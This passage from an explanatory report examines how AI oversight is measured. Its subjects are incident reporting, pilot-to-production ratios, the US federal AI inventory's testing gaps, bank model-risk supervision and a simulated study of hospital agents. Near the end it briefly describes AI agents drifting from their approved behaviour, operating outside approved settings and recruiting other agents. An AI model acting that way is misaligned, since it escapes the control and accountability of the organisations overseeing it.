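None of these laws requires a company to publish how many people used its system or how often. Even a complete set of reports would therefore let outsiders count incidents but not calculate their rate, as is already the case with the FDA's database.

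Researchers disagree about how much incident reporting to require. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, want mandatory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events, with voluntary reports for the rest, because vague or sweeping duties could swamp regulators with poor data. Abraham and colleagues want the EU to extend Article 73 to incidents of every kind. Limiting reports to severe events would help an agency investigate each one, but it would take years to collect enough reports to show a trend.

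California's collision rule avoids both problems. It covers a single, easily recognised event and has no severity threshold, so companies reported minor bumps as well as injuries, with up to 22 collisions reported in a month. The closest equivalent for a chatbot company might be a yearly figure for conversations about suicide and the share its models handled badly. OpenAI has voluntarily published most of this information once. Google, whose Gemini is the second most used chatbot, had not released a comparable figure by May 2026.

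## Pilots, production systems and completed tests in government and banking

Incident databases only cover things that have already gone wrong. An organisation's own records can provide an earlier indicator, the pilot-to-production ratio. This is the number of AI systems the organisation is still trying out divided by the number it uses routinely. A company with 50 pilots and 10 production systems has a ratio of 5.

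That ratio could describe a careful company that tests everything and rejects most of it. It could equally describe a company whose projects stall because nobody budgeted for the next step. The ratio also depends on how long pilots and production systems last. If the numbers are steady from year to year, then

ratio = *d*<sub>p</sub> / (*c* × *d*<sub>s</sub>),

where *d*<sub>p</sub> is the length of a pilot, *d*<sub>s</sub> is the working life of a production system, and *c* is the share of pilots that go into production. Suppose production systems last two years. A company with a ratio of 5 is then adopting 10% of its pilots if a pilot lasts one year, and 30% if it lasts three.

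A falling ratio is just as ambiguous. In this invented example, two insurers start from the same position.

| | Pilots | In production | Of these, tested | Ratio | Validation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both insurers at the start | 50 | 10 | 9 | 5.0 | 90% |
| Insurer A, a year later | 50 | 40 | 36 | 1.3 | 90% |
| Insurer B, a year later | 50 | 15 | 9 | 3.3 | 60% |

Insurer A has quadrupled its production systems and its ratio has fallen sharply, but its testing has kept up. Insurer B moved slowly but tested none of its new systems. Someone who looked only at the ratio would worry about Insurer A instead of Insurer B.

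### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure about pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. News coverage turned this into the claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail.

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. The 95% without such a tool in production therefore include organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four reached production. For general-purpose chatbots, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had implemented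 one, so 80% of those that ran a pilot went on to implementation.

The sample is also small. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations, and the true share could be from about 1% to 16%. The definition of success was strict, since users or executives had to report a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that hundreds of people use every day could fail that test if nobody had measured its effect.

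Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, was among the critics who said the report did not support its headline number. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended tools of that kind. The researchers called their own figures only directionally accurate.

Even if the figure were sound, it would be weak evidence about oversight, because the report measured commercial success. When a pilot fails because the tool makes mistakes, the testing has worked. The report's finding on personal AI tools is more relevant. Employees at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used these tools for work, though only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. That use enters daily work without a pilot, so neither number in the ratio includes it.

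### The US government's inventory

The US government is a better case because it publishes both the stage each AI project has reached and the state of its testing. Civilian agencies must report their AI uses every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to label each use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired.

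The 2025 federal AI inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). It leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which had 378 uses by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' independent rebuild of OMB's file, breaks the uses down by stage.

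| Stage | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| Not stated | 338 | 9% |

The pilot-to-production ratio is 0.42, or 1.85 if pre-deployment projects count as pilots. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a total of 1,818 uses deployed or piloted, but the table shows 1,480. The difference equals the number of uses with no stated stage, 338.

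The growth rate is also uncertain. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, apparently because it uses a later and fuller count for 2024. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses went from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had begun to report research projects it used to leave out. Without NASA, the total grew by about 50%.

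Agencies must follow stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. They must test these uses before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and offer people a way to appeal. The inventory lists 445 high-impact uses, 12% of the total, and 215 of them are at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

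Of those 445, agencies reported completed testing for 45 (10%) and testing in progress for 82 (18%). They left the testing field blank for the other 318. AI Analytics rightly treats a blank as missing information, since an agency may have tested a system without filling in the form. The share with completed testing is therefore between 10%, if none of the 318 had been tested, and 82%, if all of them had. Agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 uses.

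The denominator is also too broad, because it includes projects that agencies have not deployed and so don't yet need to have tested. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required risk-management information.

### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Agencies had already missed one deadline under similar rules, which the Biden administration set in March 2024 for AI uses that affected rights or safety. When that year's deadline arrived, 206 of the 227 uses agencies had identified (91%) received extensions of up to a year, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for reducing newly discovered risks and for impact assessments.

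The Trump administration replaced those rules but kept most of the safeguards. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo dated April 3, 2025, gave agencies 365 days to document the safeguards for each high-impact use and required them to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply.

Some agencies were far behind as the deadline approached. None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, while still working on the app's assessment.

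FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies responded to the deadline. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended anything that fell short. The VA filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. If OMB's central file does not yet reflect that update and all 90 have completed testing, known testing coverage would rise from 10% to about 30%. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled some high-impact uses as not high-impact. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

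An agency that can't meet a requirement may ask its chief AI officer for a waiver, but FedScoop found almost none. One of the few, at the Energy Department, was for a document search tool at Los Alamos that was not classed as high-impact anyway. The small number is weak evidence of compliance, because agencies had easier ways to avoid the requirements. Relabelling a use as not high-impact removes all of them at once. A waiver covers only specific requirements, and the officer has to justify it in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify it again every year.

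Calling a use a pilot has much the same effect, because OMB exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has approved them. Federal agencies label their own projects, whereas in California the state decides when a robotaxi company moves from testing to deployment.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the Department of Homeland Security's July inventory with the January version. ICE had moved its licence-plate reader back to "pilot" and deleted every safeguard field, although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. The January version had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as pre-deployment, but ICE had been using it since June 2025. The Coast Guard had listed a system for spotting people in the water as a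 pilot, though it had been operating since September 2024.

So the table listed some tools in daily use as "pilot" or "pre-deployment", and moving the licence-plate reader to another row raised the pilot-to-production ratio without the department explaining any change. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because once a label determines whether an agency has to test a system, the label becomes a poor guide to how the agency uses it.

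The high-impact label has the same weakness. Agencies decided that 110 AI uses were not high-impact even though OMB presumes they are, usually because the AI is not the "principal basis" for a decision. Homeland Security accounts for 49 of them. One is ELITE, which helps ICE choose neighbourhoods to raid, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, calls the definition extremely narrow. The Department of Health and Human Services has 447 uses, the most of any agency, and classes only two of them as high-impact.

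Some evidence suggests that agencies are not gaming the inventories wholesale. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those previously flagged as affecting rights or safety kept the stricter label. Agencies downgraded 32 and upgraded eight. NASA told FedScoop that most of its systems are in research because the standards for human spaceflight are so strict, a plausible explanation.

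But the high-impact label has continued to narrow in places. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A month later, the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency, which had reported no high-impact uses, that it needed better classifications (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

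The blank safeguard fields were an easily visible warning. Agencies published their lists from January 2026, up to three months before the deadline, and the problem had been visible in the 2024 extensions more than a year earlier. The inventory does not record incidents, so the lead time before any harm is unknown. ICE used its "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond, for about seven years and has since retired it without giving a public reason.

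If 85% of deployed high-impact uses have gaps in their records, flagging them all also can't narrow the search much. Even if every use that later failed were among the 85%, the failure rate among flagged uses would be about 1.2 times the rate for all uses (1 divided by 0.85). A narrower sign might do better, such as a deployed use with no test after two deadlines, or one that an agency moved back to "pilot" without reducing its scale. Nobody has checked either sign against complaints or court rulings.

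### What bank supervisors can count

Banks publish no comparable list of AI systems, so outsiders rely on supervisors' surveys. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 British financial firms in 2024 and found that 75% were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. Firms rated 16% of their uses as highly material to the business. They reported some automated decision-making in 55% of uses, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

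A better sign of weak oversight in the same survey is that only 34% of the firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, about double the share in 2022, which probably explains much of the gap in understanding. These figures don't measure validation coverage, though, because a firm can test a supplier's model thoroughly without understanding its inner workings, as the hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis score did.

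In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, published proposals for monitoring AI adoption. It found that most authorities were at an early stage and lacked common definitions, which makes figures from different countries hard to compare. They also struggled to judge how critical an AI service was to a bank. The Board suggested a range of indicators, especially of how far banks depend on the same few suppliers, and urged authorities to align their definitions. This would help show how many banks one supplier's failure could affect. The indicators would measure adoption and concentration, so supervisors would need to ask separately what each bank had tested.

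In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator issued guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model. The regulators ask banks to validate their models, with people independent of the developers doing the critical work, and to keep an inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asks federal agencies for a similar inventory, but the banks' inventories are open to examiners and not to the public.

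The banking agencies' decision in 2026 to leave agentic AI outside their model-risk guidance therefore affects measurement as well as safety. If a bank has 200 conventional models, all validated, and adds 50 untested AI agents, its validation coverage under the guidance stays at 100%, but its true coverage falls to 80%. Banks still have a general duty to manage their risks, and many will probably validate their agents anyway. But supervisors no longer have a standard list that would show the gap.

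The questions that supervisors were asking banks about autonomous systems in October 2026 may partly replace it. If supervisors asked every bank how many agents it had in production and how many of those had been validated, they could calculate the coverage figure. They have not published any such figures.

Counting completed tests may also work less well for agents. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the user sets an agent's goal but the agent chooses the means, can recruit other agents, and may drift from its original behaviour as it works. A pilot in March is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in September than it would be for a fixed formula. Knowledge of the risks is also split between the developer, which knows the model's weaknesses, and the bank, which knows how it will use the model. Reed and colleagues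 argue that supervising after the fact stops being a workable way to manage risk. They quote a 2026 FCA review warning that regulators may be unable to identify who was responsible for an AI's decision. For agents, it would be worth recording the date of the last test as well as whether one took place.

### A simulated test of early warnings

Hospitals have begun to use agents too. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) tried to test whether governance measures can predict trouble with these agents. They simulated three imaginary hospital organisations, which started with 4, 10 and 22 agents and added more every month. The agents did jobs such as scheduling patients, checking insurance and watching for sepsis. They ran the six-month simulation 1,000 times for each organisation under each of four levels of governance.

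Every month the program generated random failures at fixed rates. For example, an agent had an 8% chance of drifting from its approved behaviour and a 5% chance of losing the person responsible for it. Prakash and colleagues then compared each month's share of agents without an owner, and share operating outside approved settings, with the rate of incidents in the following month.

| Organisation | Agents at the start | Correlation with next month's incidents |
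|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 0.42 to 0.43 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.59 to 0.60 |
| Large | 22 | −0.47 to −0.48 |

A correlation of 0.6 means that the measure accounts for about 36% of the variation in the next month's incidents, which would be a useful warning if it held in real hospitals. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 18%. In the large organisation the correlations were negative, so more ownerless agents went with fewer incidents a month later. Prakash and colleagues suggest that incidents there levelled off while the measures kept rising, and conclude that each size of organisation may need its own thresholds.

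The results are weak evidence because the researchers chose all the rates themselves and did not calibrate them to any hospital's records. The base rates for the seven kinds of failure add up to 0.32 per agent per month, and the simulated incident rate in the medium organisation without governance is about 0.3. The simulation largely reproduces its inputs, and a correlation between two of its outputs mostly reflects how the program links them.

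The program also makes ownership decay when there is no governance. Two series that both rise over six months will correlate even if neither causes the other, and if one levels off or falls, the correlation can turn negative. Each run has only five pairs of consecutive months, too few to separate a warning from a shared trend. Running the program 1,000 times makes the estimates more precise, but the assumptions remain just as unrealistic.

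Prakash and colleagues calculated these correlations only for organisations with no governance. A real hospital in that position would have no register of its agents, so it could not count those without an owner. A hospital with a register would presumably also reassign some ownerless agents, which would change the relationship the simulation measured.

The researchers acknowledge most of this. They describe the results as projections, list the mixed correlations among their limitations and call for pilots in real hospitals to calibrate the rates. A real test would need several dozen hospitals to log ownerless agents and incidents every month for a year or two. It would also need a threshold fixed in advance so that the researchers could count false alarms, which a correlation does not measure.
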